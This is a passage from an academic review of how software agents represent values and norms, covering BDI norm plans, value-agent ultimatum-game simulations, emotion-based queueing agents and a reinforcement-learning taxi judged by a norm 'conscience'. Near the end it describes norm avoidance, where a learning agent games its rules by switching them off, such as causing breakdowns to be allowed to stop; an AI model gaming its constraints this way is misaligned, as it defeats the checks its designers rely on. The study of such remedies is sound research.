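Next, the designer links the norm's goal to the agent's ordinary plans. The ticket norm holds when someone rides public transport, so the link belongs in the public transport plan. It can go at the start of the plan if the agent can buy a ticket online at any time, but it has to come after the step of going to the station if only the station sells tickets. For the ban on phone calls, the designer replaces every phone call in the agent's plans with a link to the ban's goal and moves the call itself into the "violate" and "not applicable" plans.

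The designer then adds valuings to the plans. The "comply" plan gets the valuings of the extra step, namely the cost of a ticket and the money's support for a public good. The "violate" plan gets the valuings of the norm's "or else", namely the expected fine and a loss of reputation. The public transport plan inherits the valuings of the norm it links to, because otherwise the agent would compare driving with a train ride that seems free.

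At run time, the agent picks a plan that is "best" in the following sense:

```
best(p) = p is usable now, and there is no other usable plan q
          for the same goal such that the agent prefers
          the valuings of q to those of p
```

The preferences don't have to rank every pair of plans, so several plans can be best at once. The programming language's normal selection mechanism then picks one of them. The preferences only have to be free of cycles. This guarantees a best plan whenever at least one plan is usable, because if every usable plan had another usable plan preferred to it, following those preferences would eventually lead back to an earlier plan.

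### The price of a ticket

In the running example, a ticket costs 1, the expected fine is 1.5, driving costs 2 and a shared ride costs 3. The agent prefers faster options, and among equally fast ones it prefers the cheapest. Values change this comparison. An agent that values sustainability treats sustainable options as one step faster than they are, so the train ties with the car on speed. The agent also multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects its attitude to spending money on a public good.

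For an agent that values sustainability, the costs compare as follows. The paper gives no figure for cheap driving, so the 0.8 in the last row is an illustration:

| Public-good factor | Train with ticket | Train without ticket | Driving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | buys a ticket |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | rides without a ticket |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | drives |

The agent with a factor of 0.5 supports public spending, so the ticket feels cheap to it. The agent with a factor of 2 knowingly breaks the norm. An agent that was merely indifferent to the public good would presumably count a ticket at its actual price of 1 and still buy one, because the fine costs more. To ride without a ticket, an agent needs a factor above 1.5, which means that it resents spending money on public transport more than spending it on other things.

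In the last row, the norm changes the choice of transport. If the agent didn't know about the norm, it would consider the train free and take it. The norm adds at least 1 to the cost of the train, which makes driving cheaper. Driving breaks no norm, since the ticket norm applies only to passengers. However, a rule about paying for public transport has led an agent that values sustainability to drive. Stronger concern for the environment wouldn't change this, because sustainability can raise the train by only one step of speed, and after that only cost counts.

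An agent that doesn't value sustainability never considers the ticket. It drives because driving is fast, and if it has no car, it shares a ride at a cost of 3.

Winikoff and colleagues write that people usually don't just compare the price of a ticket with the expected fine. Following a norm can also make people feel like good citizens and spare them the embarrassment of getting caught. The preferences cover feeling like a good citizen through the public-good factor. Loss of reputation appears among the valuings, but it doesn't affect the choice because the example's preferences compare only speed and cost. A designer who wanted embarrassment to matter would have to add a preference that takes it into account.

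### How much the demonstration shows

Winikoff and colleagues implemented this scenario in Jason, a widely used BDI language, and showed that the agent complies, violates or switches to driving when it should. The method therefore works on one example, but they did not compare it with another method, measure how much it slows an agent down, or try it on a large system. They suggest later testing it on a simulation of the COVID crisis, which its programmers currently have to redesign for each new norm.

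They also argue that designers can change the norms easily. To exempt children under five, for example, the designer edits only the definition of a paying passenger. A norm for concession tickets takes more work, because a passenger can break it either by riding with no ticket or by riding with a concession ticket but without the card that entitles them to it. The designer gives this norm two "violate" plans with different expected fines, and changes the commuting plans only to link them to the new norm.

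In another variation, the agent may work from home up to three days a week, preferably not on days with certain meetings. It sets out for the office to respect these norms, but the trip fails. It is now running late, and being on time for the meeting matters more to it than being there in person, so it works from home and breaks the norm. The agent first planned to comply, and decided on the violation only when that plan failed. In *Programming norm-aware agents* (2012), Alechina, Dastani and Logan similarly let an agent accept a sanction if meeting an obligation would prevent it from achieving an important goal.

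### Prohibitions that require looking ahead

The method handles bans on actions but has difficulty with bans on conditions. Suppose the norm is that nobody may be on a train without a ticket. No single action in the agent's plans is called "being on the train without a ticket", so the designer has nothing to replace with a link. The agent would have to work out in advance which of its plans lead to this condition, and standard BDI platforms don't support this reasoning. Winikoff and colleagues work around the problem by forbidding the action that leads to the condition, here boarding without a ticket. This often works, but the two norms aren't equivalent. A passenger whose ticket expires halfway through the journey has broken the first norm but not the second.

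Hübner, Yan and colleagues add the missing foresight in *Anticipatory Thinking in Normative Contexts* (2026). Their agent must cross a grid to reach a destination, and the direct route leads through a zone that is closed to traffic at certain times. Before committing to the goal, the agent copies its mental state and the system of norms into a simulated world, where the copy carries out its usual plans. If the copy breaks a norm, the agent searches its existing plans for a combination that avoids the violation, preferring the one that departs least from its usual choices.

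In two tests, the agent finds a solution that nobody programmed for that particular norm. In the first, the ban takes effect after step 10, so the agent cuts through part of the zone before then and goes around the rest, a shorter route than avoiding the zone altogether. In the second, the ban covers only the first ten steps, so the agent waits for six steps and then takes the direct route.

Simulating the usual plan takes little compute because the copy always takes its preferred action, so there is only one future to simulate. The simulation's accuracy depends on the agent's model of the world, and in this version the world is fully visible, contains no other agents and produces no unexpected events. If the search finds no plan that complies, the agent gives up its goal. Hübner and colleagues leave deliberate violation to future work, so their agent would stay at home rather than ride one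 stop without a ticket. Their method complements that of Winikoff and colleagues. An agent could use simulation to predict that a plan will lead to a forbidden condition, then use valuings to decide whether to go ahead anyway.

### Two norms for one cigarette

The smoking ban in the café is the easier type of prohibition because smoking is an action. The designer replaces "light a cigarette" in the smoker's plans with a link to the ban's goal. But his friends' norm requires the action the law forbids, and its "comply" plan is to light a cigarette. The designer has to decide whether to replace that action with a link to the ban's goal too.

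Without the link, the smoker joins his friends and never considers the law. With it, he may prefer to comply with the ban. If so, he doesn't smoke, but the plan for complying with his friends' norm still finishes successfully, and the program treats that norm as kept. Winikoff and colleagues don't run into this problem because none of their examples has two norms that require opposite actions.

A designer could avoid it by treating the smoker's four courses of action as rival plans for a single goal, such as spending the evening, and giving each plan the valuings of every norm it keeps or breaks:

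| Plan | Usable when | Valuings |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke at the table | always | with friends, expected fine, breaks resolution |
| Smoke outside together | the friends agree to go | with friends, breaks resolution |
| Stay and not smoke | always | teasing |
| Go home | always | alone |

Suppose the loyal smoker prefers any plan labelled "with friends" to any plan without that label, and among the labelled plans he prefers those without a fine. He then smokes outside if his friends come along and at the table if they don't. He needs no weights for this, and he doesn't have to decide whether teasing is worse than going home. But the designer has to foresee the conflict and list the combined options by hand, whereas the method of Winikoff and colleagues lets the designer add norms one at a time.

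### Testing the norm after making a plan

Kammler, Mellema and Dignum, in *Agents dealing with Norms and Regulations* (2022), put the decision about a norm later than a norm filter does. Their agent first chooses a goal and a plan. It considers breaking a norm only if the plan or its next action conflicts with one:

```
if the chosen plan or action conflicts with norm n
    if n demotes values that are important to the agent
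        carry out the plan and break n
    else
        look for another action or plan with the same purpose
        if there is none, make a new plan for the goal
        if that fails, give up the goal and generate a new one
```

Their example is a restaurant owner during the COVID pandemic, when a new norm promotes safety by limiting the number of guests according to the size of the restaurant. The owner's most important values are power and achievement, and his most pressing need is to make money. He first responds legally by adopting the goal of cutting costs, and uses cheaper meat in dishes such as goulash, where the sauce hides the difference. Later, a group of regulars arrives with a new colleague when the restaurant is full. Because income matters much more to him than safety, he lets in a few more guests than the norm allows.

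The same norm affects other people differently. Occasional guests start to book ahead, while regulars barely notice the limit because they already have a table every Friday. Guests who care about sustainability may stop coming when they find out about the cheap meat, although the norm has nothing to do with meat. A model that treated the limit only as a cap on guests would leave out these reactions and predict little more than a loss of income.

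Kammler and colleagues use different vocabulary from that of a value filter. Their "ideals" are long-term goals, such as making money, that are tied to needs and that the agent never fully achieves. In their model, needs have the leaking tanks that Heidari and colleagues attach to values, and the agent refills them by reaching short-term goals. Values stay constant and determine which needs are urgent, which goals matter and which norms the agent may break.

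As worded, the test for breaking a norm is too permissive because it covers only the values that the norm demotes. Suppose an owner ranks safety first and achievement second. The test would have him break the limit on guests because it demotes achievement, which is important to him, even though it promotes safety, which he ranks higher. The test should also include the values that the norm promotes, as a norm filter does. This would not change the result for the owner in the paper, who ranks safety low. Kammler and colleagues mention further factors that could affect the decision, such as the agent's trust in the government that issued the norm.

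An agent saves effort by testing a norm only when it gets in the way of a plan. In a familiar situation, it can even repeat a stored plan without consulting its values, which is how Kammler and colleagues represent habits. But an agent that waits this long may notice some conflicts too late to avoid them. In an example from Kammler and colleagues, someone who is expected to join his colleagues in a bar after work leaves his car at home in the morning so that he won't have to choose between drinking and driving. An agent that tested the drink-driving norm only when it was about to drive home would already have been drinking. They want their agents to plan ahead in such cases by keeping track of the context and making rough plans in terms of intermediate states. They had not yet implemented the design when they published it.

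### How sanctions enter the choice

Winikoff and colleagues treat a sanction as a valuing of the "violate" plan, so it affects the agent before the agent acts. The expected fine is lower than the actual fine because inspectors don't catch everyone. Winikoff and colleagues say the fine and the probability of having to pay it should be "combined". They deliberately avoid saying "multiplied" because people tend not to calculate this way.

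Whether a violation leads to a sanction can depend on more than the chance of getting caught. Yan and colleagues write sanctions as separate rules with their own conditions. In their example, Alice has three seconds to meet an obligation. If she fails, a rule creates a fine, unless she is in an emergency. A second norm may then oblige Bob to apply the fine within two seconds, and if he doesn't, another rule removes him from the system. A violator can therefore avoid a fine because nobody noticed the violation, an exception applied, or the person responsible for applying it didn't act. Suppose inspectors check 10% of passengers and fine 80% of those they catch without a ticket. An agent that multiplies the fine by both probabilities would count a fine of 20 as 20 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.6.

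Some sanctions have no obvious price. Yan and colleagues apply their rules to a small yoghurt-filling plant, where a filling unit that makes five errors in a row gets no further orders. Another sanction lowers the unit's standing with the agent that assigns the work. Valuings can represent such consequences directly, with labels such as "no more orders", so the agent can prefer to avoid them without converting them into money.

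Kammler and colleagues extend the ADICO format with a deadline and a "repair" part, which specifies how to undo a violation and is separate from the punishment. When the software detects that an agent has broken a norm, the repair and the punishment both take effect in the next time step. The restaurant owner might have to send the extra guests home and pay a fine.

### A fine is not just a price

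An agent that treats a fine as a price sees paying 1 for a ticket and paying an expected 1.5 for riding without one as two ways to buy the same journey. An agent that respects the norm sees the violation itself as a reason against riding without a ticket, whatever the expected fine.

The ticket example contains only the first kind of agent. The commuter with a public-good factor of 0.5 counts the ticket as costing only 0.5, so he looks like a good citizen. But if the inspectors go on strike and the expected fine drops to 0, riding without a ticket costs less than 0.5, and he stops paying. The same is true for any factor above 0.

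One way to model respect is to add a fixed cost for breaking the norm, which the agent counts even if nobody finds out. With a cost of 3, the agents choose as follows:

| Public-good factor | Ticket | No ticket, inspectors working | No ticket, inspectors on strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, fine as price | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5, respects the norm | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 2, fine as price | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
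| 2, respects the norm | 2 | 4.5 | 3 |

Both agents that respect the norm buy a ticket in either situation, including the one that resents paying for public transport. Such an agent would still break the norm to save more than 3, but it sets this limit itself, so the limit doesn't depend on the size of the fine or the number of inspectors. A designer who wants a norm that the agent never breaks to save money can rank compliance above cost instead of giving it a number, so that the agent compares costs only between plans that comply.

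The norm filter can determine whether breaking a norm counts against a plan in itself. It does if the norm passes the filter; otherwise, only the fine and other consequences count. The agent still needs the three plans for a norm it has rejected, because the fine is the same whether or not the agent agrees with the norm.

After a violation, an agent that treats the fine as a price can settle the matter by paying it. An agent that respects the norm has still done something it considers wrong, and may have a reason to buy a ticket at the next station even if nobody fines it. A designer can put such an action in the separate "repair" part that Kammler and colleagues describe.

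Kammler and colleagues also describe internalised norms, which agree with the agent's own values. The agent would behave the same way without the norm. If the government raised the limit on guests, a restaurant owner who had internalised the old limit might not let in more, while one who kept to it only out of respect for the law would fill the extra tables.

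## How well agents with values and norms reproduce human behaviour

An agent can have a sensible reason for every choice and still behave unlike the people it represents. The psychological evidence that Mercuur and colleagues review suggests that giving agents values should help somewhat in reproducing human behaviour. In the European Social Survey, people's values predicted 15 different actions in every country studied, although a review of environmental psychology found the link between values and actions consistent but weak. Norms, meaning what people think others do or expect, account on average for 34% of the variation in people's intentions, and intentions explain about half of the variation in behaviour. To find out whether an agent with values resembles people more than one without, researchers have to build both and compare their choices with human choices.

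### Dividing money

Mercuur and colleagues studied this using the ultimatum game, in which two players divide a sum of money. The proposer demands a share and offers the rest to the responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people reject offers as high as 40% of the total.

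The human data come from five of the six studies in a meta-analysis and contain 5,950 demands and replies. A typical experiment had 16 proposers and 16 responders, who kept their roles, stayed anonymous and met a new partner each round. Mercuur and colleagues set the total at 1,000 and compared three types of agent, plus a mixture of the last two:

- **Learners** want only money. A learner keeps a score for each of eleven possible shares, picks one with a probability proportional to its score, and adds what it earns to that score. For a responder, the share is the highest demand it will accept.
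- **Value agents** weigh wealth against fairness and never learn.
- **Norm agents** do what they think others expect. A responder rejects any demand above the average of those it has seen. A proposer demands the midpoint between the lowest demand it has seen rejected and the highest it has seen accepted, so after a rejected 700 and an accepted 500 it demands 600. Without any experience, it acts at random.

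A value agent calculates its utility from the money *r* that it would receive:

```
importance of wealth   = 1 + d/2
importance of fairness = 1 − d/2

wealth(r)   = r / 1000
fairness(r) = 1 − |500 − r| / 500

utility(r)  = − importance of wealth   / (wealth(r) + c)
              − importance of fairness / (fairness(r) + c)
```

Here *d* is how much more the agent cares about wealth than about fairness, and *c* is a constant, presumably there to avoid dividing by zero. A rejection counts as full fairness and no wealth.

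The division lets agents demand amounts between half and everything, because it puts a large penalty on giving up the last bit of fairness. With a plain weighted sum, like the one for scoring norms, every agent would demand either exactly half or everything. Each extra unit of money above half would add the same amount of wealth and remove the same amount of fairness, so an agent that gained from demanding one more unit would gain from demanding them all.

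### One round

People arrive at the laboratory with a lifetime of experience in sharing things. To imitate this, the agents played practice rounds until their behaviour stabilised, which took about 500 rounds for learners and 15 for norm agents. Mercuur and colleagues then checked whether the agents' averages fell within the 95% confidence interval around the human average for first rounds:

| | Average demand | Standard deviation of demands | Demands accepted |
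|---|---|---|---|
| People | 562 (interval 547–576) | 129 | 81% (interval 76–85%) |
| Learners | 551 | 259 | 60% |
| Value agents | 561 | 104 | 82% |
| Norm agents | 494 | 178 | 50% |

Only the value agents match people on both average demand and acceptance rate. Learners make realistic demands on average, but only because the responders reject so many high ones. Norm agents reject half of all demands because about half are above the average that a responder has seen. Different starting conditions can make norm agents' demands match people's, but their acceptance rate always ends up at 50% or 100%.

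In a mixed population of 32 agents, the average demand still matches human behaviour when up to half of the agents follow norms, because they adopt the norm that the value agents set. The acceptance rate matches only when very few agents follow norms. For a single round, then, values improve the fit, but adding norms does not improve it further.

The value agents' close fit is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the model had two adjustable numbers and two averages to match. Mercuur and colleagues drew *d* from a normal distribution and tried about 80,000 combinations of its mean and standard deviation. The best fit had a mean of −0.55 and a standard deviation of 1.14, so the average agent cares more about fairness than wealth.

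The formula also means that no value agent ever demands less than half, because that would be both less profitable and less fair. This differs from human behaviour in a way the averages don't show. Mercuur and colleagues describe human demands as normally distributed, and a normal distribution with the human mean and standard deviation would put about three in ten demands below half.

About one fitted agent in ten has a *d* below −2, so it gives wealth negative importance. Such an agent prefers less money to more and rejects every offer, even an equal split. Unless the program discards these agents, they account for more than half of the model's rejections. Mercuur and colleagues want to explain rejections by a concern for fairness, but that concern would not lead an agent to reject an equal split.

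### Ten rounds

When people play ten rounds, their demands rise slightly, while their acceptance rate dips and then recovers. To test whether agents reproduce this pattern, Mercuur and colleagues initialised the learners and norm agents with the human first-round data, then compared them with people over rounds 2 to 10.

The learners' averages fell outside the human interval for both demands and acceptance, although they reproduced some of the rises and falls. Norm agents matched human demands in almost every round, but their acceptance rate dropped to about half right after the first round. No mixture of value and norm agents matched all the human results. With about 10 norm agents out of 32, most points fell within the human interval, but acceptance didn't recover after round five the way it does among people.

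Mercuur and colleagues conclude that agents with both values and norms do best overall, since value agents can't learn and norm agents accept too little. This seems right as a description of their four models, but the case against value agents is weaker here than it looks. People's behaviour changes so little over ten rounds that agents repeating the first-round averages might also stay within the interval much of the time. Mercuur and colleagues reject value agents because these agents can't change, without counting the rounds in which their behaviour would fit.

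Mercuur and colleagues built their main insight, that values are static and norms dynamic, into the agents as an assumption, so the simulation does not test it. The simulation does show that learning from others can move agents towards human behaviour, as with the proposers over ten rounds, or away from it, as with the responders.

The mixture's biggest limitation as a model of a norm filter is that each agent uses either values or norms for its whole life, so no agent uses its values to accept or reject a norm. Mercuur and colleagues chose this split for its simplicity, citing a meta-analysis of 30 behaviours in which attitudes mainly drove some people and norms mainly drove others. They leave agents that use both to future work.

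Nobody measured the players' values either. In *Simulating Human Routines*, the thesis that reprints the study, Mercuur (2021) asks whether differences in values explain more of the variation in how people in 15 small-scale societies played the ultimatum game. Economic differences and the degree to which people took part in markets already explained a substantial part of it. A researcher could first measure values in each society and then test whether the model gets the demands right without any fitting.

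### Merchants with three reasons not to cheat

Afshar Sedigh, Purvis and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of different belief facets on agents' decision*, address the conflict between personal, social and legal norms more directly. Their agents, based partly on the BDI model, have an internal belief about a rule, a perception of what their peers would punish, and an understanding of the official rule and its enforcement.

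In one example, Alex is taking a critically ill person to hospital and reaches a red light. He may believe that all rules must be followed, see his neighbours waiting at the crossing, and notice a working traffic camera. Going against his own belief leaves him worse off even if nobody is watching. The neighbours' disapproval matters only if they are there to see him, and the official penalty only if the authorities find out.

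The agent combines the three as follows:

```
utility = revenue
          − w × internal cost
          − (1 − w) × social penalty × monitoring by peers
          − official penalty × official monitoring
```

The weight *w* comes from two scales of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a personality questionnaire. An agent with a high *w* gives more weight to its own beliefs and less to its peers. Official penalties count fully for every agent.

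Suppose, with invented numbers, that embezzlement would earn a merchant 1, with an internal cost of 0.8, a social penalty of 0.6 with monitoring of 0.5, and an official penalty of 2 with monitoring of 0.2. The internal cost is weighted by *w* and the social penalty by 1 − *w*. If *w* is 0.7, the utility is 1 − 0.56 − 0.09 − 0.4 = −0.05, and he stays honest. If *w* is 0.3, it is 1 − 0.24 − 0.21 − 0.4 = 0.15, and he cheats. An agent that thinks little of a rule has a lower internal cost for breaking it, but the formula doesn't filter the rule out, because the social and official penalties still reduce the action's utility.

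The agent learns what its peers expect by asking close friends who have at least as much experience as it does. Each friend's answer combines its own belief with what it thinks others expect, again weighted by *w*. The agent gives this new information a weight of 0.7 and its earlier view a weight of 0.3. A private belief can therefore become a custom if enough agents disclose it.

#### The East India Company and New Julfa

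Afshar Sedigh and colleagues applied the model to two trading organisations of the 17th century and later. The English East India Company paid its traders low fixed wages, rarely held hearings to settle disputes, and housed them in permanent settlements in India. The Armenian merchants of New Julfa, near Isfahan in Iran, shared profits with their traders and had courts. Their traders moved around a network that stretched from Tibet and Manila to Marseille and Venice.

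The simulation reduces these differences to how fair the institutions are (set to 0.6 for Julfa and −0.4 for the Company) and whether traders move. Afshar Sedigh and colleagues ran all four combinations 30 times each, with 500 agents over 250 simulated years. Each year, every trader with more than three years of experience compares honesty with several random violations and chooses the option with the highest utility. In the unfair societies, wages fall in year 70, when the organisation legalises private trade, and from year 100 traders struggle to pay their living costs.

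Fair institutions reduced the share of cheaters the most, and mobility reduced it moderately. Both also made the violations less serious in the long run. According to Afshar Sedigh and colleagues, mobility helps because traders who move lose most of their colleagues, so they have fewer chances to form strong friendships and tell each other what they really think of the rules.

The comparison with history is loose. Afshar Sedigh and colleagues quote one historian on Company employees who recorded advance payments to fictitious Asian merchants and used the money for their own trade. Another historian writes that letters from Julfa rarely mention cheating, although merchants may have had other reasons not to write about it. These accounts support the claim that cheating was worse in the Company than among Julfa merchants, but they don't give a rate to compare with the simulation. Afshar Sedigh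 and colleagues acknowledge that the real Company was much worse than the simulated one.

They also conclude that internal beliefs are crucial for following rules, because cheating increased in year 100, when the penalty for violating those beliefs fell. But the program directly lowers this penalty as soon as traders become desperate, so an increase in cheating is to be expected. A run without internal beliefs would have better tested whether the model needs them.

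All three terms in the merchants' formula count against cheating, so the merchants don't face the smoker's problem. Friends' disapproval can be too weak to stop a trader from cheating, but friends never demand that he cheat. An office example in the paper is closer to the café. An employee sees a colleague copying private documents on the company's machine, which the rules punish with dismissal. He thinks the rule is too strict, and his colleagues consider it taboo to report each other. But if he is the colleague's manager, reporting may be part of his job. Afshar Sedigh and colleagues describe this case but don't simulate it.

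### Fixed values and a changing custom

In *Agents with Dynamic Social Norms* (20th International Workshop on Multi-Agent-Based Simulation, 2019), Heidari, Wijermans and Dignum keep each agent's values fixed and let the norms of its group change. They treat a norm as a shortcut from a value to an action. An agent that values universalism could work out for itself that it should donate to the community, or it could follow a norm of donating. If two norms conflict, the agent can compare the values behind them.

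Nobody announces the norm. Each agent infers it from what the other members do:

```
group norm = average of the other members' actions, weighted by their status
decision   = P × group norm + (1 − P) × personal preference
```

*P* grows as the agent sees the norm repeated. In the published settings it rises slowly to about 0.26 after nine time steps, then jumps to 0.68 after ten and reaches 0.77 after nineteen. If members stop following the norm for long enough, *P* falls and the agent eventually drops the norm. In the reported runs, agents seem to follow the norm with probability *P* and their own preference otherwise, although the formula looks like a compromise between the two.

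The simulation starts with a group of four agents that value power highly and have a norm of donating 5% to 10%. Four others value universalism highly and usually donate about 50%. Heidari, Wijermans and Dignum let them join in two ways:

- If they join one at a time, and each adapts before the next arrives, the norm doesn't change. The newcomers mostly donate 10% and only rarely 50%.
- If all four join at once, the original members notice that donations have changed and drop their old norm. After some back and forth, the group settles on about 27%.

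The same eight agents, with the same values, can therefore end up with very different norms. This doesn't fit well with the claim that values keep norms stable. When the newcomers arrive one by one, the norm survives because they are outnumbered and copy the majority, mostly against their own values.

It is also unclear whether the simulation needs values. In these two scenarios, values affect the outcome only through the amount an agent prefers to donate. If the newcomers gave half out of habit instead, the same rule would produce the same result. Heidari, Wijermans and Dignum call the scenarios preliminary, and they don't run a version without values or compare the donations with human data.

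### What a direct test would need

The three studies give very different amounts of support for adding values to an agent:

| Study | Human evidence | Numbers chosen or fitted | Simpler model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercuur and colleagues | 5,950 demands and replies | two for the value agents, plus the number of norm agents in a mixture | yes, learners who want only money |
| Afshar Sedigh and colleagues | historians' accounts of two organisations | fairness set by hand, most other numbers drawn at random | none |
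| Heidari, Wijermans and Dignum | none | the length of each phase and the shape of *P* | none |

The ultimatum game is the only one of these tests that a model could clearly fail, and most of the models failed it in some way. Even this test covers only what the agents did. Mercuur, drawing on work by Moss and Edmonds, argues that a simulation explains behaviour better if its inputs and mechanism are also checked against evidence. For value agents, this would mean measuring people's values beforehand and asking them afterwards why they chose as they did.

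None of the three studies compares how agents resolve a conflict between a law, a custom and a personal rule with how people resolve it. The smoking-ban simulations don't either, because they could be compared only with whole countries. The restaurant owner's decision to break the COVID limit is a worked example without data.

A direct test could use a questionnaire to measure each participant's values, then present a series of choices in which legal, social and personal norms conflict. The researcher would fit the competing models to some of the choices and use them to predict the rest. A model that fit the first set only because it had many free parameters would predict the remaining choices poorly.

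The researcher would need to study choices for which the models make different predictions. Suppose a café owner puts health first and enforces the smoking ban. If he filters norms by their content, the fine is his only reason to obey a rule about the size of the no-smoking sign. If he ranks legal norms above the others whatever their content, he will also put up a sign of the required size. If he only copies other café owners, his sign will look like theirs. Since the link between values and actions seems to be weak, the researcher would need many such choices and many participants to tell these explanations apart.

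## Where the value orderings and the norms come from

The smoker in the café can't filter or rank anything until someone supplies his norms, a table of how each norm affects his values, and an ordering of those values. In most of the models so far, the designer entered all three by hand, which is enough to show that a mechanism works. But a program that represents a particular person needs that person's norms and values, and an error in one input can mask an error in another.

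### Writing in the law

Laws are the easiest norms to obtain because an authority has published them. A designer can copy a smoking ban into the five parts of ADICO, but the agent still has to recognise the things a law is about, and no sensor detects "theft". *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) handles this with constitutive norms, which specify what counts as what. In one example, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the shop's manager.

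A smoking ban needs similar rules. The designer has to decide whether an e-cigarette counts as smoking, and whether a terrace with a roof and three walls counts as inside. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent breaks the law while believing that it complies. The statute may not settle such cases, so the designer also has to update the agent when a court rules on them.

A personal norm has no published text, and often only its owner knows about it. The program has to ask the owner because it can't infer the norm from behavior alone: a smoker who keeps breaking his resolution to quit behaves like one who never made it.

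### Recognising a custom

Some agents in earlier simulations work out a social norm themselves, such as the group members who average each other's donations. But they already know that the norm concerns donations and only have to find the amount. A newcomer to a shop has a harder task. By watching customers stand in line, he can learn who does what and when, which gives him the attributes, the aim and the condition of a possible norm. He can't tell whether they *must* stand in line, because they may be doing so only because the door is narrow. He sees the "must" and the "or else" when someone pushes in and the others get angry.

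Even anger at someone who jumps a queue is ambiguous evidence of a norm, because the customers behind him may be angry only about the time they have lost. Disapproval from the customers in front of him is better evidence, since they have lost nothing.

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021) build such reactions into a BDI agent in *Noe*. Their agents move between home and a grocery store that serves eight customers per time step. They lose health at every step, restore it by eating, and die when it reaches zero. When the store is full, an agent can wait in line or jump the queue. Agents who see someone jump the queue direct a negative emotion at the offender and a positive one at those who wait. Each emotion is a number that fades within two steps.

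A Noe agent chooses its action as follows:

1. It observes the emotions that others around it express.
2. For each possible action, it activates the norms that apply and estimates the result of keeping or breaking them.
3. It multiplies this result by a factor that depends on the emotions around it. An agent among angry people therefore takes the consequences of a violation more seriously.
4. It performs the action with the best result, then feels good or bad about itself depending on whether it kept the norm.

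Dying costs an agent 500 points. Keeping the norm and feeling good about it brings 1 point, and breaking it and feeling bad costs 1. Tzeng and colleagues compared four societies of 400 agents over 3,000 steps and averaged ten runs:

| Society | What its agents do | Norm kept | Deaths | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | always wait in line | always | 55.3 | 8.95 |
| Anarchy | jump the queue when they can't get food | 22% | 81.6 | 5.45 |
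| Sanctioning | learn from earlier rewards and penalties | 88% | 169.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe | also consider emotions and likely outcomes | 99% | 54.0 | 8.95 |

The Noe agents adopted the norm after about 100 steps, and the sanctioning agents took about 1,500. Tzeng and colleagues conclude that sanctions and emotions together enforce norms better than sanctions alone. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of emotions, because Noe agents also anticipate severe consequences such as death, which sanctioning agents ignore. Waits were short in the sanctioning society because about 42% of its members died, which left fewer people in line. The Noe agents also behaved almost identically to the agents programmed to obey, seemingly because of their emotions.

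Every Noe agent has the queueing norm in its "norm base" from the start and learns how seriously to take it, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can discover a norm. The agents also perceive each other's emotions perfectly and never fake them, but Tzeng and colleagues acknowledge that recognising real emotions is hard. The smoker, for example, would have to tell whether his friends' teasing is a penalty or a joke. An agent that could do this might treat repeated anger at the same action as evidence of a prohibition, store the prohibition with the anger as its "or else", and pass it to the value filter.

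### How norms reach an agent that learns

A reinforcement learning agent has no library of plans. It learns which actions bring the most reward by trying them and receiving a numerical reward after each one. Alcaraz compares such an agent to Pinocchio, who does whatever brings a reward and needs a cricket as his conscience. In his design, π-NoCCHIO, the conscience is a program called the judge. It contains a model of each stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer or the police, with that stakeholder's arguments about when a norm applies.

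Suppose the agent is a taxi and a norm forbids it to stop on the road. With an invented emergency, the norm reaches the taxi in four steps:

1. The taxi stops on the road because its passenger is ill. The judge turns the new state into facts: the taxi is on the road, it has stopped, the passenger is ill, and an ambulance is waiting at the next corner.
2. The stakeholder models turn these facts into arguments. The user's model contains the argument that illness is an exception to the ban. The police model contains the reply that the taxi should drive on to the ambulance.
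3. The judge works out which arguments survive. The reply defeats the exception, so the ban applies after all.
4. Since the ban applies and the taxi has broken it, the judge returns −1. If the taxi had complied, or if the exception had survived, it would return 0.

When two arguments attack each other, the judge favours the one from the higher-ranked stakeholder. If this doesn't settle the conflict, the judge treats the norm as not applying.

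The taxi keeps two estimates for every action, one of the future reward and one of the future violations. Alcaraz takes this idea from an earlier agent by Neufeld. The standard rule for updating such an estimate is:

```
new estimate = old estimate
               + α × (signal + γ × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)
```

The signal is the reward or the judge's verdict, α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ sets how much weight later steps get. In the basic version, the agent discards every action whose expected violations exceed a threshold and picks the most rewarding of the rest. If every action exceeds the threshold, it keeps only those with the fewest expected violations.

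If letting a healthy passenger out on the road brings a reward of 10 and one violation, while driving on to a lay-by brings a reward of 8 and no violation, then with a threshold of 0.5 the taxi drives to the lay-by. It would do so even if stopping on the road brought a reward of 1,000. In a weighted sum of reward and violations, a large enough reward would outweigh the norm.

Alcaraz tests the parts of the system separately. A simulated taxi has to learn its job while following the norms, and the thesis compares two ways of selecting its actions. A second algorithm, ARIA, extracts the exceptions to a norm from data about behaviour, so that the designer doesn't have to list them all. Alcaraz compares ARIA's accuracy with a common classifier's on standard datasets. This measures how well the extracted arguments predict a label, not whether they match people's reasons. ARIA must also be given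 the norm in advance, so, like Noe, it doesn't discover norms.

While developing the system, Alcaraz noticed that an agent can learn to game its norms by switching them off, a problem he calls norm avoidance. For example, if taxis may stop on the road only after a breakdown, a taxi could learn to cause breakdowns. The thesis tests remedies in small environments that vary whether the agent or an outside event switches the norm off, whether the agent can reach its goal without breaking any norm, and whether a second goal leads it through a state that switches the norm off. When there is such a second goal, the agent may have a legitimate reason to enter that state, and a remedy shouldn't stop it.

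The stakeholder ranking in π-NoCCHIO doesn't explain why some ways around a norm are acceptable, but values could help. A smoker who steps outside escapes the smoking ban, and the staff still get clean air. A café owner who re-registers the café as a private club may also escape the ban, but leaves the staff in the smoke. An agent that accepts the ban for the sake of health would have a reason to treat these cases differently.

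### Asking people what they value

Questionnaires like Schwartz's measure how important people find each value, so a designer could take an agent's ordering from someone's answers. The order carries over easily, but the weights don't. Suppose the smoker rates health at 3, belonging at 5 and lawfulness at 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. Dividing each answer by the total gives weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which are those of the torn smoker. If the same questionnaire numbers its six boxes from 0 to 5, his answers become 2, 4 and 1:

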